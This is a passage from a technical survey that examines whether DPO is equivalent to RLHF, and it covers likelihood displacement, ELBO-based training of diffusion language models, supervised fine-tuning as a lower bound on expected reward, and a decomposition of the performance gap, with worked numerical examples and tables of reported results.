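Several methods in the previous section build on DPO, which is justified by a proof that it has the same optimum as RLHF rather than by an error bound. *Direct Preference Optimization* presents the method as a way to optimize the same objective as RLHF. The proof is correct, but it applies to exact solutions of two idealized problems. Several known failures of DPO training occur where the proof's assumptions do not hold.

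### From the optimal policy to a loss

For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is because the penalized objective of any policy $\pi$ on a prompt $x$ equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$.

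Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable sum $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward differences in the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators' choices follow the true reward $r^*$, whose optimal policy is $\pi^*$, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

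DPO puts the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

For the minimizer of this loss to be the RLHF optimum under the true reward, five things must hold:

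- Annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which real preference data often contradict.
- The policy class contains $\pi^*$. The derivation allows any distribution over responses, while a language model can produce only the distributions that some setting of its weights gives.
- The comparisons cover the relevant responses. The loss depends only on probability ratios between responses that annotators compared, so it determines the whole policy only if chains of comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt. Many datasets have just two responses per prompt.
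- There are enough labels for the recorded frequencies to match annotators' choice probabilities.
- Training reaches the global minimum.

RLHF has to meet similar conditions. Its reward model class must contain $r^*$, up to a constant for each prompt, and reinforcement learning must find the best policy.

### Must the optimum favor the preferred response?

Yang and colleagues argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response in every data pair a higher probability than the other one.

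Let $y_1$ be the better response, $\Delta > 0$ its advantage in true reward over $y_2$, and $\delta(\pi) = \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)$. The formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\delta(\pi^*) = \delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \Delta/\beta.$$

If the reference policy favors the worse response strongly enough, $\delta(\pi^*)$ is negative and the condition fails. The paper's theorem states that DPO and RLHF then optimize different objectives.

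A small example contradicts this. Let $\Delta = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -3$, so the reference policy favors the worse response by about 20 to 1. The RLHF optimum has $\delta = -3 + 2 = -1$ and still favors the worse response by 2.7 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose $y_1$ 73.1% of the time, so the expected DPO loss on this pair is

$$-0.731 \log \sigma\big(0.5(\delta+3)\big) - 0.269 \log \sigma\big(-0.5(\delta+3)\big).$$

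The expected loss is lowest when $0.5(\delta+3) = 1$, which again gives $\delta = -1$. The two objectives therefore have the same optimum, even though it favors the worse response. Moving the policy further, to $\delta = 0$, would make the two responses equally likely but raise the expected loss from 0.582 to 0.605.

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in general, because DPO's expected loss is always lowest when $\beta\,(\delta(\pi) - \delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})) = \Delta$. The paper concedes in its appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of $\delta(\pi^*)$, and it gives the same formula for both optima.

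The proof reaches a different conclusion because it switches losses. It uses the Bradley-Terry probabilities to show that the condition is sufficient, but counts only labels in which $y_1$ wins to show that it is necessary. The second loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\delta(\pi)-\delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})))$, which keeps falling as $\delta(\pi)$ grows. In the example, moving from $\delta=-1$ to $\delta=0$ lowers this loss from 0.313 to 0.201, so the RLHF optimum does not minimize it.

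But the same move would lower the loss by the same amount if the reference policy favored the better response, with $\delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 3$ and an RLHF optimum at 5. So the theorem from the first section, that some policy has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum when the condition fails, is true only for one-sided labels. With those labels, such a policy also exists when the condition holds.

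One-sided labels are still a problem because most datasets record only one choice per pair. If a policy can fit each pair separately, its loss has no minimum at any finite $\delta$. A reward model that can fit each pair separately has the same problem, since its reward difference for the pair also grows without limit. In practice the two methods can differ, because developers can stop reward training early, and a reward model that averages over similar pairs keeps its differences finite, so the KL penalty still restrains the policy in the next stage. Raheja and Pochhi describe another solution, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that is lowest when the implicit reward difference is 1. This keeps $\delta$ finite with a single label, but it gives every pair the same target regardless of how strong the preference is.

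The condition does describe a limit of the KL penalty. When the reference policy is bad enough, any method that penalizes distance from it will keep some of its bad preferences. In the example, the optimum favors the better response only if $\beta$ is below 1/3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF produces the same outcome, but they call it an optimal trade-off in RLHF and a pathology in DPO.

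They also found that the condition failed for 45.5% of preference pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$. This is weak evidence that the reference policy is bad, because $\delta$ compares the probabilities of complete responses, which tend to fall with length. The standard deviation of $\delta$ across pairs was 47 nats, while $\Delta/\beta$ averaged 0.2. At an average of one nat per token, a response that is 50 tokens longer than the other has a log-probability 50 nats lower. A policy can therefore write good answers while giving each long good answer a lower probability than some short bad one.

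### A loss with an added margin

The remedy in the paper is constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(\pi)]$ to the RLHF objective to reward the policy for favoring the preferred response. The corresponding loss subtracts a margin from the difference inside DPO's $\sigma$:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

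The paper proves that with a large enough $\gamma$, the optimum favors the preferred response in every pair. CPO therefore changes the objective instead of restoring the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. No policy can meet the new requirement if annotators have given opposite judgments of the same pair.

The margin cannot have its literal value for long responses, because $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ becomes too large. It is about $10^{30}$ for a 100-token response with an average token probability of one half. The paper also describes a constant margin, and the experiments presumably used a moderate value. The derivation approximates the optimal policy's probabilities with the reference policy's. The error bound for this step requires $\gamma$ to be at most $\beta/(2e)$, even in the most favorable case. At $\beta = 0.1$ that limit is 0.018, but the experiments used $\gamma = 0.25$.

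CPO nevertheless scored higher than DPO and SimPO on two benchmarks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CPO on UltraFeedback prompts had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rates were 32.6% for CPO, 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO.

The gap grew when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the data, then trained on the remaining, correctly labeled pairs. The last two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by a newer model than before.

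| Data used to damage the reference | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These results are good evidence that a stronger push away from a poor reference policy helps, but they are not evidence that DPO and RLHF have different optima, because RLHF with the same reference policy and $\beta$ would have the same anchor. The table has only one DPO result per reference policy, so it is unclear whether a smaller $\beta$, which also loosens the anchor, would have worked equally well.

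Another test changed the DPO loss by setting every negative $\delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to zero, which guarantees that the optimum favors the preferred response. This version had a win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO, so that guarantee cannot fully explain CPO's advantage.

### When the policy or reward model is too limited

DPO and RLHF are not equivalent, even with perfect data, when the policy class does not contain $\pi^*$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves a DPO version of Pukdee and colleagues' result about reward models. Among the implicit rewards $\beta \log w$ that the policy class can express, DPO selects the one that best approximates annotators' choices on the compared pairs. If the class can express the true reward, DPO finds the RLHF optimum, whatever the sign of $\delta(\pi^*)$. Otherwise, the result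 depends on which pairs annotators compared.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a reference policy that gives them equal probability. The policies have a single parameter $\theta$ and give the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Making the first response more likely therefore makes the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits them by setting $\theta = 1/\beta$. The table shows the outcome for $\beta = 2$ and unlimited data.

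| Policy | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 19% | 1.88 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 41% | 2.08 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 45% | 2.13 |

DPO can thus leave the policy worse than the reference policy it started from. This can't happen in RLHF with the true reward, because RLHF can always keep the reference policy at zero penalty. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fitted rewards can vary in directions that do not affect the RLHF solution near the reference policy. In their language model experiments, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. Their analysis treats the set of implicit rewards as flat, an approximation that is accurate only for large $\beta$.

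RLHF can suffer from a limited reward model too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO by expected true reward minus the KL penalty, assuming unlimited data and exact optimization.

| Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Reward class contains $r^*$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods are optimal |
| No | Yes | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
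| Yes | No | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both classes express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

When only the policy class is inadequate, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy in the class. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, does not always do as well, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its gradient resemble RLHF's. When only the reward class is inadequate, RLHF loses information that DPO can still use. If both classes are inadequate but express the same rewards, online DPO can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

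Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy and true reward, and online DPO did better with the full policy and weak reward model. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, probably because the reward model was more limited than the policy. With the full policy and true reward, RLHF gained a clear advantage when the researchers scaled up the rewards, as their analysis of online DPO predicts.

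When the reward class is adequate, RLHF has an unusual advantage in the experiments because it uses the true reward instead of learning it. The experiments also use online DPO, while the theorem about a weak reward class concerns ordinary DPO.

Shi and colleagues argue that, in practice, a policy is more likely to be inadequate than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a DPO policy has to represent, for each possible next token, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r^*/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations. This quantity can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

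DPO can also need more data than RLHF. In a two-token task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward of the first token, a suitable reward model has a mean squared error of order $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$ or less after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With $d=4{,}096$, $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.09 and 0.41. However, $d/n$ falls faster as $n$ grows, so beyond about 200,000 comparisons the bounds no longer imply that RLHF does better. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit ones when data were scarce.

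The choice of method may still matter less than the data. Raheja and Pochhi cite a study in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%.

### Falling probabilities and other training failures

DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses in test data dropped sharply after DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, which can widen while both fall.

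A drop in a response's probability can be correct, even if that response is the preferred one in its pair. The RLHF optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r^*/\beta}/Z$, which is below 1 if the response's reward is below $\beta \log Z$, a kind of average reward under that policy. If both responses in a pair have rewards below this level, the optimal policy makes both less likely.

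Training does harm when the lost probability goes to a worse answer. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

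The coverage assumption fails here because no comparison includes the answer that gains probability. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never" in every comparison, the reference policy gives "No" 85%, "Never" 5% and "Yes" 5%, and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that gives these answers 95%, 1% and 3% has a DPO loss of 0.61. A policy that gives them 1%, 0.001% and 98% has a lower loss of 0.51, although it almost always answers "Yes".

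The network affects which low-loss policy training finds. If each answer had its own adjustable score, a gradient step favoring "No" over "Never" would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave "Yes" unchanged, making "No" more likely. In a language model, the answers share parameters. The step moves the model's internal representation along the difference between the output vectors of "No" and "Never". When those vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder can point toward "Yes" and raise its score. The one-word experiments also show that displacement can occur without long responses or many training examples, which earlier work had proposed as causes.

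The same effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such prompts, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the responsible pairs, they summed the model's hidden vectors over each response and scored each pair's similarity as the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised loss on preferred responses.

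DPO can also fail when each pair has too few labels. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and others in which DPO's implicit rewards grew toward infinity and even preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability. The one-sided loss permits this because it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens.

DPO can also drift far from the reference policy because its loss doesn't include the KL divergence on the model's own responses. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data that cover all policies, while for online reinforcement learning the data need only cover the optimal one. Song and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, computed on fresh samples, to the DPO loss. The argument that DPO needs the broader coverage relies on a counterexample, a policy far from the reference whose implicit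 reward is nearly correct. Gopalan and colleagues note that it is unclear whether DPO would return that policy.

Raheja and Pochhi report that DPO models also over-optimize, sometimes before the end of the first pass over the data. Even if DPO matched RLHF exactly, this could still happen, because the optimum they share depends on the learned reward.

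## Lower bounds used in place of likelihood and expected reward

DPO and the policy-gradient methods in earlier sections need the probability that a model gives to a complete response. An ordinary language model generates tokens from left to right, so this probability is the product of the token probabilities. Diffusion language models fill in tokens in varying orders, which makes the probability infeasible to compute, so developers train on a lower bound of its logarithm instead. A similar lower bound connects supervised fine-tuning with expected reward.

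### The likelihood of a diffusion language model

A masked diffusion model starts from a row of mask symbols and replaces them with tokens over many steps. It can reach the same response by many routes, and the response's likelihood is an average over all of them. If the model fills in one token at a time in random order, a 256-token response has about $10^{507}$ routes.

Let $P_s(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ when the model fills in its tokens in order $s$. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

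$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_s\big[P_s(y)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\log P_s(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). A program can estimate it by masking random tokens and scoring the model's predictions for them. The two sides are equal only if every order gives the response the same probability.

*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the bound with responses of two tokens, each A or B. Suppose the model always gives A a probability of 0.5. The response AA then has a probability of 0.25 whichever token is generated first, and the ELBO is exactly $\log 0.25$. Suppose training then changes the probability of AA to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ when the second token is generated first, and to $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ when the first token is generated first. The likelihood of AA rises to 0.41, but the ELBO falls to $\log 0.09$.

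If AA is a bad response, training that lowers its ELBO can therefore make it more likely. Raising the ELBO of a good response is safer, because the log-likelihood can never be below the ELBO, but this doesn't guarantee that the log-likelihood rises. If the log-likelihood starts at −10 and the ELBO rises from −14 to −12, the log-likelihood could still fall to −12.

### Why a difference of two lower bounds is not a bound

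Preference training compares the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses, and replacing both with lower bounds can reverse the comparison. Suppose the true log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses are −10 and −12, and their ELBOs are lower by 4 and 0.5. The ELBOs are then −14 and −12.5, so the model appears to favor the rejected response when it actually favors the chosen one. The difference between the ELBOs can be above or below the true difference, depending on which ELBO is further below its log-likelihood. A lower bound on the true difference requires a lower bound on the chosen response's log-likelihood and an upper bound on the rejected response's.

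Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, replace all four log-likelihoods in the DPO loss with evidence lower bounds (ELBOs). They argue that the gap between each bound and its log-likelihood is negligible for a well-trained model with a continuous-time diffusion process, and that the symmetric form of the loss reduces the remaining error.

The symmetry helps because the loss compares each ELBO with the reference policy's ELBO for the same response. If the reference policy's gaps in the example were also 4 and 0.5, the errors would cancel. They always cancel at the start of training, when the two policies are identical. Later, the error depends on how much training has changed each gap. Continuous time does not remove the gap by itself, since the two-token example already uses the continuous-time ELBO. The claim therefore depends on the model being well trained, and a preference loss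 does not reward the model for giving the same probability in every order.

The main theorem in *LLaDA 1.5* concerns a different error, which comes from estimating each ELBO with a few random maskings. It bounds the resulting bias in the loss by the average standard deviation of the estimated preference score. This bound approaches zero as the number of maskings grows, but the gap between ELBO and likelihood remains. Masking at as many different noise levels as possible and using the same maskings for both policies lowers the bound. With eight maskings per ELBO and 350,000 preference pairs, the method improved an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

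*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same substitution for larger models, with 16 and 100 billion parameters. It calls the ELBO a "principled proxy" for the likelihood and uses it to train these models by reinforcement learning. The objective is a clipped policy ratio, whose logarithm is again a difference between two ELBO estimates.

### Sandwiched Policy Gradient

A policy-gradient method weights the log-likelihood $\log\pi$ of each sampled response by its advantage $A$, here the response's reward minus the average for its prompt. About half the advantages are negative, and for those, replacing $\log\pi$ with the ELBO gives an upper bound on $A\log\pi$ instead of a lower bound. Sandwiched Policy Gradient (SPG), from Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, uses the ELBO when $A$ is positive and an upper bound on $\log\pi$ when $A$ is negative. Every term is then at most $A\log\pi$,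 so the total is a lower bound on the intended objective.

The upper bound comes from averaging powers of probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $i$, and let $b \ge 1$. For each position, SPG averages $p_i^b$ over random maskings that hide the token, and computes

$$U_b(y) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i} \log \mathbb{E}\big[p_i^{\,b}\big].$$

The theorem states that $U_b$ is an upper bound if $b$ is at least the number of tokens. For smaller $b$, it is an upper bound only after adding a constant. In the two-token example, where the true likelihood is 0.41, $U_2$ equals $\log 0.41$, but $U_{1.5}$ is $\log 0.34$ and $U_1$ is $\log 0.25$, both too low to be upper bounds.

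The experiments use $b$ between 1 and 2 for responses of 256 tokens. The paper drops the constant because it does not affect the gradient, but its size determines whether the bound is informative. For 256 tokens, 128 equal masking steps and $b=1.5$, the formula gives a constant of about 212,000 nats. Since a log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, the upper bound is vacuous, and lowering it does not constrain the likelihood. In the continuous-time version the program uses, the constant is infinite.

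The toy case suggests another reason why $U_b$ might help. Suppose a token has probability 0.9 under one masking and 0.1 under another. The gradient of the ELBO is nine times as large for the smaller probability, so lowering the ELBO mostly makes the token even less likely under the masking where it was already unlikely. Lowering $U_{1.5}$ mainly reduces the larger probability, through which the model usually produces the response, because the gradient is three times as large there.

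SPG outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models. With responses of 256 tokens, it improved on the best of them by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 2.6 on the competition problems of MATH500, 18.4 on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and 27.0 on small Sudokus. To isolate the effect of the bound, the next table compares variants that differ only in how they treat responses with negative advantages. It gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three response lengths.

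| Negative advantages | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| $U_b$ | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Half ELBO, half $U_b$ | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from penalizing bad responses, even with the ELBO, which is a bound in the wrong direction. Replacing the ELBO with $U_b$ adds at most 3.7 points, and on MATH500 it lowers the score by 0.7. The best version mixes the two bounds to reduce gradient noise. These differences are small, and they are also uncertain because the researchers chose both $b$ and the final checkpoint by test accuracy.

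Other results make it unlikely that the inequality explains the gains. On every task except Sudoku, the version that uses only $U_b$ did slightly better with $b=0.5$, which the theorem excludes, than with any value the theorem permits. On Sudoku, its accuracy was 86.1% at $b=1$ and 37.7% at $b=1.5$, although the theorem covers both. Masking tokens in blocks, to resemble how the model generates text, raised the mixed version's Countdown score by 7.1 points, more than switching from the ELBO to the mixture did.

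Adding a constant to the advantages so that none is negative makes the ELBO valid for every sample, but in tests it lowered scores on Countdown to between 25% and 32%. The ELBO with negative advantages, which has no guarantee, had reached 67.1%.

### How tight the ELBO stays during training

The sandwich has a further weakness even when both of its bounds are valid. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lower bound can have a different gradient from its objective, so an update can raise the bound by narrowing the gap between the two without improving the policy. The paper describes a "double drift" in which training first widens the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, and the gradient of the ELBO then diverges from the gradient of expected reward.

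The DiPOD paper measured the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood exactly in a two-token model, whose four possible responses are easy to enumerate. The gap started at zero, then grew substantially under FPO, which uses the ELBO for all samples, and less under SPG. DiPOD adds a term to each update that raises the ELBO of all the sampled responses, good or bad, and it kept the gap small with both methods.

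For FPO without clipping, this term has the same effect as adding a small constant to every advantage. The constant shrinks the gap on average when the policy is trained with ELBOs, but would have no average effect with exact likelihoods, because the gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The shift that failed in the SPG experiments was of the same kind, but large enough to make every advantage non-negative.

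Jiang and colleagues also prove that if a full round of training on the policy's own responses brings the ELBO within $\varepsilon$ of its best value, the error in the next policy gradient is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The result assumes that the model can represent the current policy with no gap and that the training round leaves the policy's responses unchanged. The version for language models replaces the full round with a single extra term in each update, so the theorem does not cover it. The table shows this version's results with an 8-billion-parameter model and responses of 256 tokens.

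| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The improvements on the two puzzles are large but not robust. SPG's developers reported 70.7% on Countdown at this length, and against that score DiPOD's gain would be 9 points instead of 28. DiPOD lowered SPG's Countdown score by 24 points with 128 tokens and by 15 points with 512. The results also depend heavily on the size of the added term. A coefficient of 0.05 gave 80.1%, while 0.03 and 0.07 gave 55.5% and 52.7%. Jiang and colleagues used one random seed throughout and acknowledge that results can differ substantially between seeds. They measured the gap only in the two-token model, so it is unclear how much DiPOD reduced it in the large model.

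Averaging several samples before taking the logarithm makes a Jensen bound tighter. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train models on reference answers that no program can check, such as proofs. The likelihood of the reference answer is an average over all the chains of thought that the model might write first. If half of these chains give the answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.01, the likelihood is 0.455. The bound corresponds to a likelihood of 0.095 with one chain and 0.21 with two. More chains generally improved training, although they also make the gradient noisier. Because the method only ever raises the likelihood of reference answers, a lower bound is always the right kind to use.

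### Supervised fine-tuning as a bound on expected reward

A common way to improve a model is to sample responses, keep the good ones and fine-tune on them. This procedure maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the policy that produced the responses, $R$ the reward and $w$ the density ratio. Every positive number satisfies $w \ge 1+\log w$, so if $R$ is never negative,

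$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w R] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[R\,(1+\log w)\big].$$

On the right-hand side, only the average of $R \log \pi(y \mid x)$ changes during training. If $R$ is 1 for the responses that developers keep and 0 for the rest, this average is the usual objective of supervised fine-tuning on the kept responses.

The two sides are equal at the reference policy, where every ratio is 1. Any policy that raises the bound above its starting value therefore has a higher expected reward than the reference policy. Raising the ELBO does not guarantee a higher likelihood, because the gap between the two at the start of training is unknown.

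The bound quickly becomes loose as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The bound replaces a ratio of 3 with 2.1, and a ratio of 0.1 with −1.3. The 500-token response from the first section, whose tokens each became 1% more likely, has a ratio of 145, which the bound replaces with 6. If 10% of the reference policy's responses are correct, a policy that gives only those correct responses has an expected reward of 1, but the bound is only 0.33.

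This looseness is harmless when rewards are 0 or 1 and the model can represent any policy, because the policy that maximizes the bound is then also optimal. With graded rewards, maximizing the bound can produce a suboptimal policy. For example, if two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.5 and 1, the bound is highest when the policy gives the better one two thirds of the time, for an expected reward of 0.83 instead of the maximum of 1. Developers can improve on this by sampling from the new policy and repeating the procedure, which makes the bound tight again at the new starting point.

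Negative rewards reverse the inequality. A response with reward −1 and ratio 0.1 contributes −0.1 to the expected reward but +1.3 to the supposed bound, and its contribution to the bound grows without limit as the policy makes the response rarer. Adding a constant $k$ to every reward restores the inequality but loosens the bound by $k\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \Vert \pi)$.

### Reweighting the demonstrations

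Qin and Springenberg (2025) propose to tighten the bound with importance weights. In place of the reference policy, the proof can use any auxiliary distribution $q$ that covers the same responses:

$$J_R(\pi) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{q}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,R\,\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi}{q}\Big)\Big].$$

The bound is now tight where $\pi = q$, so $q$ should stay close to the policy during training. But the weights $q/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ then become as uneven as density ratios, and a few responses can dominate each update. Computing the weights also requires the probabilities under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which are unknown if people wrote the demonstrations.

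Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a different weighting in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They observe that supervised fine-tuning has the same gradient as reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/\pi(y \mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration and zero otherwise, so the least likely demonstrations get the largest rewards. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the $1/\pi$ factor by multiplying the loss by the model's own probability.

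For whole responses, the resulting gradient is exactly the gradient of the probability of reproducing the demonstration word for word, so that target needs no bound. But the gradient is practically zero for long texts, since a 500-token demonstration whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about $10^{-23}$. DFT therefore weights each token by its own probability, which maximizes the sum of the token probabilities instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% on five benchmarks before training. After training on 100,000 mathematics solutions, it averaged 23.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.2% with DFT.

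Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, interpret DFT as a particular choice of $q$ and prove that it gives a strictly tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning whenever the demonstrations have unequal probabilities. But their bounds omit the terms that do not depend on $\pi$, leaving only a weighted average of log-probabilities. This average is never positive and their reward is never negative, so both bounds in the theorem are vacuous. Their reward is also 1 only for an exact copy of the demonstration, whereas the benchmarks accept any correct answer.

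Their explanation of DFT's instability does not depend on that theorem. DFT gives more weight to demonstrations that are already likely under the model, which makes them likelier still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) counters this with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Subtracting a penalty from a lower bound leaves a valid but looser bound, so any benefit must come from more stable training. The table shows average accuracy on medical questions with LLaMA-2-7B (31.4% before training) and on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B (12.6% before training).

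| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

In mathematics, most of the improvement came from DFT's weighting, and with 30,000 examples DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT (27.7% against 27.2%). In medicine with 10,000 examples, the weighting and the penalty each did worse alone than ordinary fine-tuning, but together they raised accuracy by almost 9 points. This interaction doesn't follow from either the original bound or the reweighted one.

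## Splitting the performance gap into reward error and optimization error

The likelihood bounds in the previous section concern whether training improves the reward it uses, not whether that reward is right. A trained policy can fall short on either count. An identity behind most RLHF guarantees separates the two. For a comparator $\pi^*$, a trained policy $\hat\pi$ and a learned reward $\hat r$,

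$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r]}_{\text{comparator underrated}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}_{\text{optimization error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]}_{\text{trained policy overrated}}.$$

The learned rewards cancel on the right-hand side, so the identity holds for any two policies and any reward model.

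Suppose the comparator's average true reward is 0.8 and its average learned reward is 0.7. The table shows how the gap splits at three points in a training run.

| Checkpoint | Learned reward | True reward | Comparator underrated by | Optimization error | Policy overrated by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
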